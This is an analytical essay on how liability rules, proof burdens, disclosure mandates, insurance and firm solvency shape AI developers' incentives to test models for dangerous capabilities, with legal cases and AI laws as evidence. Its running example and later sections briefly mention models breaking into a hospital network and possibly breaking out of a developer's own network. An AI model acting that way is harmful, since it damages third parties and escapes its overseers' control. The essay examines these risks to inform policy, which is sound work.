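### Testing under three rules

Suppose a developer thinks its new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and an 80% chance of being harmless. Without an extra safeguard, a dangerous model would cause expected harm to other people of $100 million. A safeguard costs $20 million and would cut that harm to $10 million. A reliable test costs $2 million. These numbers are illustrative, and from here on they are in millions of dollars.

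The expected total cost, whoever pays it, is 20% × 100 = 20 if the developer neither tests nor installs the safeguard. Installing the safeguard without testing would raise the total to 20 + 20% × 10 = 22. If the developer tests, it buys the safeguard only when the model needs one, and the total falls to 2 + 20% × (20 + 10) = 8. Testing therefore saves society 12 compared with doing neither.

Whether it also saves the developer money depends on the liability rule.

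| The developer is liable | Cost to it of not testing | Cost to it of testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if it actually knew of the danger | 0 | 2 + 20% × (20 + 10) = 8 | Not testing |
| Strictly, whatever it knew | 20% × 100 = 20 | 2 + 20% × (20 + 10) = 8 | Testing |
| For negligence, with a duty to test | 20% × 100 = 20 | 2 + 20% × 20 = 6 | Testing |

The first rule resembles the one for domestic animals. A developer that never tests pays nothing, and other people bear the expected harm of 20. If it tests, it pays for the test and, when the model is dangerous, for the safeguard and any harm the safeguard doesn't prevent. Not testing therefore saves the developer 8.

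Under negligence, a developer that tests and adds the safeguard has taken reasonable care, so it owes nothing for the remaining harm of 20% × 10 = 2, which victims bear. The figure for not testing is 20 if the court blames the missing test for all the harm. A stricter court might find that a tenth of the harm would have happened even with the safeguard, which would reduce the figure to 18, but testing would still be much cheaper.

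### The theory of learning about a risk

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analysed this choice for companies that do not know how much harm they might cause. According to *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), Shavell found that strict liability leads these companies to acquire the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. The table shows that this is because a strictly liable developer bears every cost, so testing saves it 12, the same amount it saves society.

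Under negligence, the developer in the table saves 14 by testing, which is more than society's saving of 12, because victims bear some of the harm when the developer is careful. Kaplow and Shavell argued in another 1992 paper that negligence can therefore encourage too much investigation. Suppose the test cost 15 instead of 2. The total cost would be 15 + 6 = 21 with testing and 20 without it. But the developer would pay only 15 + 4 = 19 if it tested and 20 if it didn't, so it would test even though testing raised the total cost.

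This happens only if the court judges the developer's safeguards by the model's true danger, regardless of whether it was reasonable to test for that danger. If the court instead asks whether a careful company would have paid 15 for the test, the answer is no, and a developer that didn't test owes nothing. If the court considers only what the developer knew, the developer never tests. All three rules could be called negligence, and these examples support Shavell's conclusion that whether such a rule produces the right amount of information depends on its details.

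Negligence may have another advantage. Teitelbaum, of Georgetown University, and co-authors argue that when a court sets a standard of care, it also makes people more aware of how likely the harm is. If a court rules that a careful developer would have tested for a certain kind of hacking, other developers learn of the danger. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to decide what the developer should have done.

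### When test records help the plaintiff

The calculation so far assumes that victims win whenever they have a valid claim. In practice they have to prove their case, and the developer's own test records may be their best evidence.

Suppose victims succeed 35% of the time if the developer never tested, and 90% of the time if it did. Not testing then costs the developer 35% × 20 = 7 under either strict liability or negligence. Under strict liability, testing costs 2 + 20% × (20 + 90% × 10) = 7.8, more than not testing. Under negligence, testing still costs 6, because the developer can use its records to show that it found the danger and dealt with it.

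So strict liability, which gave the developer the right incentive when proof was perfect, now makes skipping the test 0.8 cheaper for the developer than running it, even though society would still be 12 better off with the test.

The advantage of negligence in this example depends heavily on the assumption that victims of untested models win 35% of the time. Under strict liability, a developer does better to test if those victims win more than 39% of the time (7.8 divided by 20). Under negligence, the threshold is 30%, so the two rules lead to different choices only when the success rate is between 30% and 39%. Using 35% for both rules also favors negligence, because a plaintiff in a negligence case has more to prove, including that a careful developer would have run the test. If that lowered the success rate to 25%, not testing would cost 5, and the developer would not test under negligence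 either.

The difficulty of proving a case against a developer that hasn't tested discourages testing more than the records from a test do. That difficulty reduces the cost of ignorance from 20 to 7. If victims won 35% of the time whether or not there had been a test, testing under strict liability would cost 2 + 20% × (20 + 3.5) = 6.7, and the developer would run the test. The extra evidence adds only 1.1, but that raises the cost of testing to 7.8, just enough to make ignorance cheaper.

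Lawyers worked through much of this for toxic products. A person with cancer who sues a chemical company has to show that the chemical can cause that cancer, and the company may be the only organisation with the money and access to find out. Ramakrishnan cites two articles from 1997. Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* discusses how the rule on proving causation gives manufacturers a perverse reason not to learn about their products. Berger's *Eliminating General Causation* explains why a corporation may rationally decide that testing and disclosure are not in its best interest.

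The comparison with AI only partly holds. It can take decades to discover whether a chemical causes cancer, but a hospital can sometimes have the missing hacking test run during the lawsuit, which could easily raise the victims' success rate above 39%. The rate would be much lower after an attack with a downloaded copy of the model, because such an attack may leave no records.

### Why strict liability is only a partial cure

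A liability rule based on what the developer knew discourages testing. Ramakrishnan thinks that holding developers liable regardless of what they knew would only partly solve this problem, even if strict liability were otherwise a good idea.

Even under strict liability, ignorance can be cheaper than testing, partly because a developer's knowledge of a danger can increase the damages it owes. A plaintiff who can show that the developer knew may get punitive damages, and an angry jury may award more for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish both kinds of award, but Ramakrishnan sees a serious drawback in that, because compensating only financial losses can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

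Strict liability can also discourage testing by making evidence of causation more important. A plaintiff who no longer has to prove carelessness can win by proving that the model caused the harm, so any evidence that the model can cause such harm helps plaintiffs more and increases the liability risk for the developer that creates it. In the calculation, having a record of a dangerous capability hurts the developer under strict liability but not under negligence.

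That contrast assumes the jury never makes mistakes. Suppose that after a remaining attack the jury wrongly finds a careful developer negligent 20% of the time. This adds 20% × 10 × 20% = 0.4 to the cost of testing, which rises to 6.4, still below the 7 for not testing. If the jury also awards punitive damages of three times the compensation, because it thinks the records prove the developer knew, the extra cost rises to 1.6. Testing then costs 7.6, which is more than not testing.

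This is probably an extreme case, since a developer that spent $20 million on a safeguard is unlikely to have to pay punitive damages. But a developer decides whether to test before anyone knows how a jury will react, and its lawyers are likely to remember the worst verdicts.

Ramakrishnan concludes that any duty to pay compensation will discourage investigation to some extent, and that strict liability is worse in one respect and negligence in another. He adds that most manufacturers of dangerous products also face pressure to investigate. In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act lets a federal agency require companies to test and report on chemicals, and consumer products and cars have their own regulators. He sees no comparable regime for AI development, so a purely self-interested AI company would have less reason to test than an equally self-interested chemical company.

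### What else a test is worth

The calculation so far counts no benefit from testing except a smaller legal bill, but companies also test for other reasons. A test for dangerous abilities may also reveal ordinary faults, show that the model is good at security work that customers will pay for, or help persuade a cautious bank to buy. Under the actual-knowledge rule, these benefits would have to exceed 8 before the developer chose to test. Under strict liability with imperfect proof, they would only have to exceed 0.8, which a commercial developer could plausibly gain from a good test of a major model.

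These benefits apply to some tests more than others. Customers care whether a model deletes their files, so a developer that wants to keep them will test for that regardless of the law. They have less reason to care whether the model can break into the network of a hospital they have no connection to. The tests that matter most to people who aren't customers may therefore have the least commercial value.

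A test can also protect the developer in court. The 90% figure is based on the assumption that test records only help the plaintiff, but under negligence the same records are the developer's best proof that it took care. Ramakrishnan accepts this, although he thinks that compiling such a record also gives the plaintiff's lawyers more to attack. Whether the records help or hurt the developer depends mostly on what it does after the test, as with Ford's crash tests. A developer that doubts it will have the time or money to fix what it finds therefore has the strongest reason not to test.

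Even a developer that has found evidence of a dangerous capability may not want to know more. Six break-ins in 20 runs are alarming but leave room for doubt, which a follow-up test on a replica of a hospital's network might remove. Ramakrishnan notes that a company with such evidence may have a strong incentive to avoid weighing it carefully or investigating further. How often companies act on this incentive is a factual question, and he warns against assuming either that AI companies care only about money or that they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

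### Compulsory disclosure

A government might try to solve the problem by making developers publish what they find. That helps people respond to the dangers developers already know about, but it can also leave developers knowing less.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are to customers. Suppose, for example, ten developers sell similar models to banks, and the banks know that one such model in five is dangerous to its users. Five of the developers test their models. On average, four find their model is safe and publish the result, and one finds a danger and keeps quiet.

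The banks now face six silent developers. One is hiding a bad result. The other five never tested, and on average one of them also has a dangerous model. That makes two dangerous models out of six, so the banks treat every silent developer as a 33% risk. The developer with the bad result is much better off than if the banks knew the truth, because it can ride on what Polinsky and Shavell call "the coattails" of the companies that know nothing.

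If the law then makes disclosure compulsory, finding a danger becomes more costly and not looking becomes cheaper. A developer that finds a danger has to admit it, so the banks treat its model as certainly dangerous. A developer now stays silent only if it has not tested, so the banks treat untested models as a 20% risk instead of 33%.

When disclosure is voluntary, a test reduces the average risk that banks see in a developer's model from 33% to about 7%, because there is an 80% chance of a clean result and a 20% chance that the risk they see stays at 33%. When disclosure is compulsory, the average is 20% with or without a test. Polinsky and Shavell show that the company still gets some value from the result because it can adjust its price accordingly, but less than under voluntary disclosure. Fewer companies will therefore pay for testing.

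Polinsky and Shavell found that society could be better off under either rule. Voluntary disclosure hides some bad results, but it also leads more companies to test. Those that get good results publish them, so customers can buy safe products they might otherwise have avoided. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple description of when one effect outweighs the other. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) had earlier considered companies that can learn about their products for free. The cost of testing matters because it gives a company an innocent reason to be silent, which is that it never ran the test. If everyone knows that a test is cheap and easy, customers have more reason to suspect that the company ran it and disliked the result.

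In this analysis, negligence produces the same results as no liability, because companies take the care that the law requires and so never have to pay. Under strict liability, it makes no difference whether disclosure is voluntary or compulsory. Customers know that the company will compensate them for any harm, so they ignore the risk, and the company builds the expected cost into its price. But if customers can take precautions, and careless customers cannot recover full compensation, a strictly liable company may want to publish even a bad result so that customers know to protect themselves.

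This analysis concerns harm to customers, but the hospital in the running example is not a customer. A bank may keep buying a model after learning that it can attack hospitals, so test results, good or bad, have little effect on the price. The effect on sales therefore gives a developer little reason either to test or to avoid testing. Disclosure may also let the hospital repair the flaw before anyone exploits it, a benefit that Polinsky and Shavell did not count. The case for compulsory disclosure is therefore probably stronger for AI models that endanger strangers than for drugs that endanger the people who take them, though a developer that expects to be sued over what it publishes still has a reason not to test.

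Polinsky and Shavell point out that mandatory disclosure would not discourage testing if the government could control testing perfectly. Actual testing rules are much cruder. For example, American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier. An AI developer could comply with a similar rule without ever running the test that would have revealed a dangerous capability.

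### Insurance

Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider liability insurance, which Shavell's 1992 analysis left out. They show that insurance can make ignorance attractive to a cautious company under either strict liability or negligence, even if the information is free.

Suppose the test costs nothing but the safeguard costs 85 instead of 20. A strictly liable developer that does not test can fully insure its expected liability for 20. If it tests, it has an 80% chance of paying nothing and a 20% chance of paying 95 (85 for the safeguard and 10 to insure the remaining harm). Testing therefore lowers its average cost to 19, but a cautious company might well prefer a certain cost of 20 to a 20% chance of paying 95. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call the risk of landing in the high-cost group "classification risk".

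With the original safeguard at 20, testing is so much cheaper on average that few companies would turn it down for this reason. Insurance is more likely to discourage testing when the available safeguards are expensive or weak, as they may be for a new kind of danger. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite studies of medical malpractice in which doctors rarely paid anything themselves and victims typically recovered no more than the policy limit. A developer in that position would have little financial reason to learn more, although its insurer could raise its premium the following year.

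### Harm larger than the developer can pay

A company can lose no more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it weakens a developer's reason to test even if victims can always prove their case.

In the first calculation, the expected harm of 100 might consist of a 10% chance of an attack that does $1 billion of damage, which the safeguard reduces to a 1% chance. Suppose the developer has only $250 million in assets. Not testing now costs it 20% × 10% × 250 = 5. Testing costs 2 + 20% × (20 + 1% × 250) = 6.5 under strict liability and 6, as before, under negligence. The developer stays ignorant under both rules because it could never pay for most of the harm that a test would prevent.

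The largest developers have far more money than that, but the worst harms are also far larger. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in either of two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, a catastrophe would bankrupt the company either way. If its assets were $800 billion, its expected loss would be $8 billion in both cases, so it would choose the more profitable release. A test that measured the difference in risk would be worthless to the company, because it would make the same choice whatever the result.

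Under negligence, the safer release may be worth choosing, since it could persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care and should pay nothing. Ramakrishnan gives a more detailed example, in which a company with assets of $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and chooses between three sets of safety measures. His figures give these costs, in millions of dollars:

| Safety measures | Price | Remaining risk | Price plus all expected harm | Price plus the developer's expected loss under strict liability |
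|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Society does best with the comprehensive measures, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic ones, at a cost of 60. A negligence rule can improve on this. If a jury would accept the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer could spend 50 on them and owe nothing. Even if it is unsure what the jury will decide, it does better with the advanced measures if the chance of the jury accepting them is more than 60%, as long as the basic measures would certainly count as careless.

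Ramakrishnan's own figures cast doubt on his view that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive measures. Those measures cost 200, while the developer's expected loss with no safety measures at all is only 100. If the jury would accept nothing less, a developer that cared only about money would go back to the basic measures and risk liability. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, makes the general point that a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes may choose to be negligent. Such a company may therefore take worse precautions if a court demands the best ones than if the court accepts good ones.

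Ramakrishnan also argues for negligence on the grounds that it gives a company's lawyers more influence. Under negligence, the chief lawyer can tell the company's leaders that following best practice on testing and safeguards might save the company from ruin. Under strict liability that is no longer true, so the lawyers lose influence to executives and programmers who may worry less about risk. This seems plausible, though the same lawyer might advise against a test whose results would look bad in court.

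The incentives can get worse after a disaster. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has caused more harm than the company can pay for, and expects to lose a lawsuit in two years. Ramakrishnan points out that it may then gamble on a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Under a negligence rule, it might hold back for fear that further recklessness would turn the jury against it. Apart from that fear, it has very little reason to test the new model for dangers, since a second group of victims could claim only the money left over from the first group's claims.

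## Evidence on whether companies avoid testing

A company that expects lawsuits can sometimes save money by not finding out how dangerous its product is. It is hard to observe whether companies do this, because a test that nobody ran leaves no results. Researchers have therefore relied on indirect evidence, such as how mock jurors punish companies that had studied a risk, or how many bad results companies had kept in their files.

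### Mock jurors

*Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) reports an experiment with 489 American adults eligible for jury service. Each read one version of a case about a fatal car accident. The manufacturer could have prevented about ten deaths by changing the car's electrical system, at a cost of $40 million or $400 per car, but had decided not to. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much.

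In some versions, the company had first weighed the cost of the change against the value of the lives it would save. The results below come from Viscusi's *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015). The last two rows are from a follow-up with 206 people.

| What the company did before leaving out the change | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis, but it thought the risk was insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
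| An analysis that valued each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| An analysis that valued each life at $3 million, the safety regulator's own figure | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that it never used | 89% | $3 million |
| An analysis, with an explanation that similar ones had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

Skipping the analysis gave the company little protection, since 85% of participants still wanted to punish it. The analysis mainly affected the size of the award. Viscusi suggests that participants treated the $3 million figure as an amount to exceed because they wanted the company to care more about safety than it already did. Better instructions may not solve the problem, since mock jurors in another experiment would not or could not follow model instructions for setting an economically efficient award (Viscusi 2002, *Punitive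 Damages*).

In every version of the car experiment, the company suspected a risk and left out a safety measure. The versions differ in whether the company had put a price on lives, not in whether it had tested the car, so the experiment is weaker evidence about testing than it seems. A developer that compared two filters and rejected the stricter one because of its cost has reason to worry about these results. But no version describes a company like the developer in the hospital example, which found a danger and added safeguards.

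A judge today might reduce the largest award, because it is 12.5 times the compensation and the US Supreme Court normally allows less. Cutting it to nine times the compensation would leave $7.2 million, which is still far more than the $1 million award against a company that did no analysis.

Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticises the wider programme of jury research to which Viscusi contributed. Exxon paid for much of this research and then cited it in its own litigation, including an appeal against a punitive award of about $5 billion for the Exxon Valdez oil spill. In one of the programme's experiments, participants read a 13-sentence summary of a trial that overwhelmingly favoured the plaintiff. In another, participants heard nothing from the defence, although other researchers have found that awards tend to fall when the defence suggests a lower figure.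 Viscusi's experiment was also a survey, so participants didn't deliberate with other jurors or hear lawyers argue both sides.

Vidmar also points out that real punitive awards are rare. Florida's state courts averaged about 23 a year between 1989 and 1998, and only about 7% of those, fewer than two a year, were in product liability cases. A well-informed company would not give up testing over odds this low, but companies may focus more on a few enormous verdicts than on the odds.

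### Ford, Chrysler and General Motors

The most famous of these verdicts concerned the Ford Pinto. Ford had estimated that a design change would cost $11 per vehicle, or $137.5 million in total, and bring benefits of about $50 million, valuing each death at $200,000. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun finds Viscusi's result unsurprising given how angrily people reacted to these calculations.

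The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that much of the popular story was wrong. Ford prepared the calculation in response to a proposed federal safety rule, and it covered fires after rollovers, not the rear-end collisions that made the Pinto notorious. Schwartz also cites a federal count of 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires, whereas critics had claimed hundreds. A columnist at WardsAuto, a trade publication, later admitted spreading the exaggerated version.

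Ford's crash tests and the cheap fixes it left out would have been damaging enough without this document. But people remember the document, and other companies could easily have concluded that Ford's mistake was writing such things down.

Later cases may have strengthened that impression. In 1997 a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after a boy died when the rear door of a minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had rejected a better latch that would have cost 50 cents per van, plus $100,000 for tooling. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion against General Motors (GM) after six people suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs' lawyers relied on a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer calculated that preventing fatal fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car, while moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59.

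An appeals court threw out the punitive damages against Chrysler, and the trial judge cut those against GM to about $1.1 billion. Viscusi selected these cases because an analysis had hurt the company, so they cannot show how often an analysis helps a company.

Viscusi thinks that such verdicts led car makers to stop studying risks systematically. The main evidence comes from GM, which in 2014 began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch that it linked to 13 deaths. By 2007 GM knew of the risk and had decided that a recall was not worth the cost. GM later commissioned a 315-page report on the failure, which mentions no safety studies of the switch. In a memo, GM also told staff to avoid "judgment words" in their documents, including "defect", "dangerous" and even "safety".

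Viscusi calls it a reasonable hypothesis that fear of lawsuits helped create this culture, but concedes that nobody has established the link. The memo is good evidence that GM tried to control what its engineers wrote, but much weaker evidence that it avoided learning about problems, since its engineers and lawyers already knew about the switch.

### Unreported chemical studies

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains evidence that one of its chemicals poses a substantial risk. In 1991 the EPA offered a deal to companies that had not done so. They could search their files, hand over the studies they should have reported, and pay a fixed penalty for each one, up to $1 million per company. By the time the programme ended in 1996, the EPA had received more than 10,000 studies.

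All of these companies had looked for dangers, or at least come across them, and then failed to report them. The programme therefore shows that hiding results was common. It does not show that companies avoided testing, because a company that had never commissioned a study had nothing to hand over and does not appear in the figures.

Some late studies were not deliberately kept secret. Companies could disagree in good faith with the EPA about which risks were "substantial". The $1 million cap on penalties also gave them a reason to submit borderline studies, because once a company owed the maximum, each further study cost it nothing and protected it from a later penalty.

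The files are consistent with the theory that companies test more when they can keep bad results to themselves. They don't prove it, since nobody knows how many studies the same companies would have run if they had expected to report every one. A similar programme for AI developers would have the same limitation, because it might reveal unpublished evaluations but not a hacking test that a developer decided not to run.

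### Environmental self-audits

In the 1990s, many American states tried to remove the legal risk of looking for problems by passing laws to protect companies that audited their own compliance with environmental rules. Some of these laws made the audit report privileged, which generally kept it out of court. Others gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they found and reported themselves. If fear of the law had been stopping companies from looking, auditing should have increased in those states. A 1998 study for the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear sign that it had.

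Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, studied a federal EPA policy that reduces penalties for violations that a company finds, reports and corrects. They compared these violations with those the EPA found itself. The self-reported violations tended to be less serious, and often involved record-keeping and reporting rather than pollution.

Pfaff and Sanchirico could see what companies disclosed but not what they had looked for, so it is hard to know why the disclosed problems tended to be small. Companies may have looked only for small problems, found large ones and not disclosed them, or fixed the large ones before anyone audited them.

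Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity for what they reported. Both protection from penalties and the threat that regulators would find the problem anyway therefore seem to have encouraged disclosure. That threat is weaker for an AI model before release, because outsiders usually cannot test it without the developer's permission.

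The comparison with AI is also loose because an environmental audit checks a factory against written rules. The company therefore knows roughly what an audit might find, whereas a test of a new model may reveal an ability that no rule covers. Immunity from a fine would also not stop victims from suing, and their claims against a developer could be far larger than the fine.

### What lawsuits bring to light

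Lawsuits can also add to what the public knows. In *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), which Ramakrishnan cites, Jacob and Shapira argue that negligence suits reveal more information than strict liability suits, because plaintiffs have to investigate the company to prove that it was careless.

Some evidence for this comes from cars. Reynolds (2016), in *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process*, found that private lawyers sometimes directly help start recalls by investigating defects. Reynolds also argues that plaintiffs uncover more when they have to compare a design's risks with its benefits, because they usually need to hire an engineer to examine it.

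GM's careful choice of words did not hide a change to its ignition switch. After a young woman in Georgia died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, her family's lawyer hired an engineer, who took apart switches from different years and discovered that GM had changed the part without changing its number.

Recent lawsuits against Meta have produced more information about risk and some evidence of how a company reacts to exposure. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users about safety, and the company faces a $375 million penalty. The same week, a California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google's YouTube in a case about a young woman's addiction to their platforms, according to Northeastern Global News. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* reports that the judge refused in June to overturn the California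 verdict.

Meta's own research was important evidence in both trials. KGI, an institute at Georgetown University, compared internal documents from US lawsuits against Meta and TikTok with the risk reports the EU requires both companies to publish. It found a consistent gap between the companies' public claims about safety and their internal data. The lawsuits revealed information that the required reports had not.

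In 2021 Frances Haugen, a Meta employee, leaked the company's research on the harm its products did. A news report that Currier reposted says that Meta then began clamping down on its research teams. *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, told a Tennessee jury in July 2026 that the company had restricted the findings of a large internal study of young Instagram users.

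Bejar's testimony, like the chemical files, is about hiding results, since Meta had carried out the study. The clampdown on research teams could be closer to avoiding tests, but the report does not identify any studies that Meta dropped. The clampdown also followed a leak, so it may reflect fear of bad publicity more than fear of liability.

### What lawyers tell AI developers

The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* raises the same concern about AI companies, which also study how their own products behave. Some published legal advice to these companies resembles GM's memo but is less crude. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, recommends explaining safety decisions in writing "with jury audiences in mind" and involving lawyers early in product development. In the same guide, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026)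 warn that plaintiffs will obtain test data and records of internal debates and use them to argue that the company put speed before safety.

A Bloomberg Government article, *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, recommends that AI companies test their models for harmful outputs and record the results, which it calls a crucial defence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance reduces nuclear operators' exposure. Applying this to AI companies is an argument by analogy, and nuclear operators have a regulator that would notice missing records.

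Published advice is also a poor guide to what lawyers say in private. A lawyer who thought a test was too risky to run would be unwise to say so in an article. Some companies may hope to protect sensitive discussions by including lawyers in them, but this protection has limits. In August 2026, a federal judge ruled that Meta had wrongly blacked out passages in its documents where lawyers gave business rather than legal advice, according to MLex (2026).

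AI companies also control what their staff say in public. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports growing frustration at Google DeepMind in London over legally binding limits on speech. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* also reports that researchers there want to discuss the risks of AI openly. Nondisclosure agreements protect trade secrets as well as reputations. They restrict what researchers can say about a danger, but not whether they can test for it.

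### What AI developers test and publish

The leading AI developers publish findings that could hurt them in court. OpenAI announced that its model had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking, and Anthropic searched its old test runs for break-ins and reported the ones it found. They do this even though lawyers can already see how to use such findings against them. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) argues that OpenAI's system card creates a contradiction that the company will struggle to resolve in a lawsuit by the insurer Nippon Life, because the card documents both the company's safety choices and the risks that remained.

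This is reasonable evidence against the most cynical prediction, that developers will avoid all knowledge of dangerous capabilities. It doesn't show that liability has no effect on testing, because developers have several other reasons to test and publish:

- **Regulation.** The EU requires adversarial testing of the most powerful models. Ramakrishnan notes that recent laws in California and New York also require developers to adopt safety protocols against serious crimes and cyberattacks by their models.
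- **Reputation and sales.** A card that describes a model's hacking skills may alarm a jury, but it also tells security companies what they would be buying.
- **Security.** A developer runs its models on its own network, so it needs to know whether they can break out.

These motives can outweigh the fear of liability for some tests but not others. They are weakest when the harm would fall on strangers and no regulator asks about it.

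Publishing safety claims also creates legal risk. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, notes that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October object to what the company said about ChatGPT's safety. A company can reduce that risk by testing more carefully before it makes a claim, or simply by claiming less.

The most direct allegations of missing tests are in the lawsuits against OpenAI over GPT-4o, the model in *Raine*. Ramakrishnan lists several later complaints that also allege shortened safety testing. One of them, from First County Bank, alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board despite knowing about the shortened tests. The complaints don't strongly corroborate each other, because lawyers often reuse each other's allegations.

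Even if the allegations are true, they are not evidence that OpenAI avoided learning about dangers for legal reasons. The plaintiffs blame the race with Google, and competition can lead to the same gaps in testing as fear of liability. A system card that omits a test would look the same in either case.

A developer's published results cannot show whether it skipped a test or ran it and withheld the result. Suppose two companies have models with the same eight dangerous abilities. The first tests for five of them and publishes all five results. The second tests for all eight and publishes the same five. Their system cards could be identical, although the first company avoided testing and the second hid what it found. If an outside evaluator discovered a sixth ability, readers would know that both cards were incomplete, but not whether either company had tested for that ability.

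Someone inside the company would have a better chance of finding out whether it avoids testing. Neely describes an arrangement, announced in October 2026, that gives six staff from the nonprofit evaluator METR access to Anthropic's offices, hardware and internal tools. METR will publish its own risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them, though it can require redactions in categories it has defined in advance. If the access covers test plans as well as results, METR could see which tests Anthropic considered and dropped.

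## Rules meant to keep developers testing

An evaluator with inside access may discover that a developer dropped a test, but it cannot make the developer run one. A legislature can require testing, or it can leave testing voluntary and change how much a company that never tested stands to lose in a lawsuit. American lawmakers proposed both kinds of rules in 2025 and 2026, and a few of the proposals would give developers more reason than they have now to stay ignorant of dangerous capabilities.

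### Laws that require testing or disclosure

Three laws and one voluntary agreement bear most directly on testing.

| | What it requires | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
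| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Broadly the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | State attorney general, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| The EU's AI Act, for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Developers must evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | European Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
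| The White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies promise an internal safety team, an external auditor and internal controls | None |

None of the four measures gives injured people a right to sue, and only the EU law requires developers to test. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it checks for dangerous capabilities but lets it choose the tests. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds the same basic pattern in SB 315, an Illinois bill that was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, and in a draft federal bill with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

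The hospital could still use these laws in a negligence claim. California courts presume that a defendant was careless if its violation of a safety law harmed someone the law is meant to protect, in a way the law is meant to prevent. The developer would answer that SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and that an attack on one hospital would not qualify.

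The Accord is the weakest of the four. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place a month later (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The controls are supposed to stop models from entering other systems "in unexpected ways", a phrase that fits the hospital attack well. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that hired no auditor would break no law, though the hospital's lawyers could cite its pledge as evidence of what it thought reasonable. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had already told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow, and asked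 for mandatory, independent audits.

Whether a legal duty changes a developer's choice depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of having to pay it. In the earlier calculation, a strictly liable developer whose test records would help its victims paid $7 million if it never tested and $7.8 million if it did. A penalty of $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53, would make testing cheaper only if the developer thought it had a more than 80% chance of having to pay. The penalty would also apply only if the developer had promised the test in its own framework, which gives a cautious developer a reason to promise fewer tests. If the developer were liable only for dangers it actually knew about, skipping the test would save $8 million, and a $1 million penalty would not change its choice. The EU's fines are large enough to matter in both cases. A company with a turnover of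 $20 billion could owe $600 million, and even a 2% chance of that outweighs a saving of $8 million.

A company may also run only the tests that a law specifies. Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that regulated companies have little reason to exceed a stated requirement, while a company that is liable for harm has a reason to look for risks that no regulator anticipated. Weil expects liability to encourage precautions such as pre-release testing and red-teaming. This effect depends on victims being able to prove their cases.

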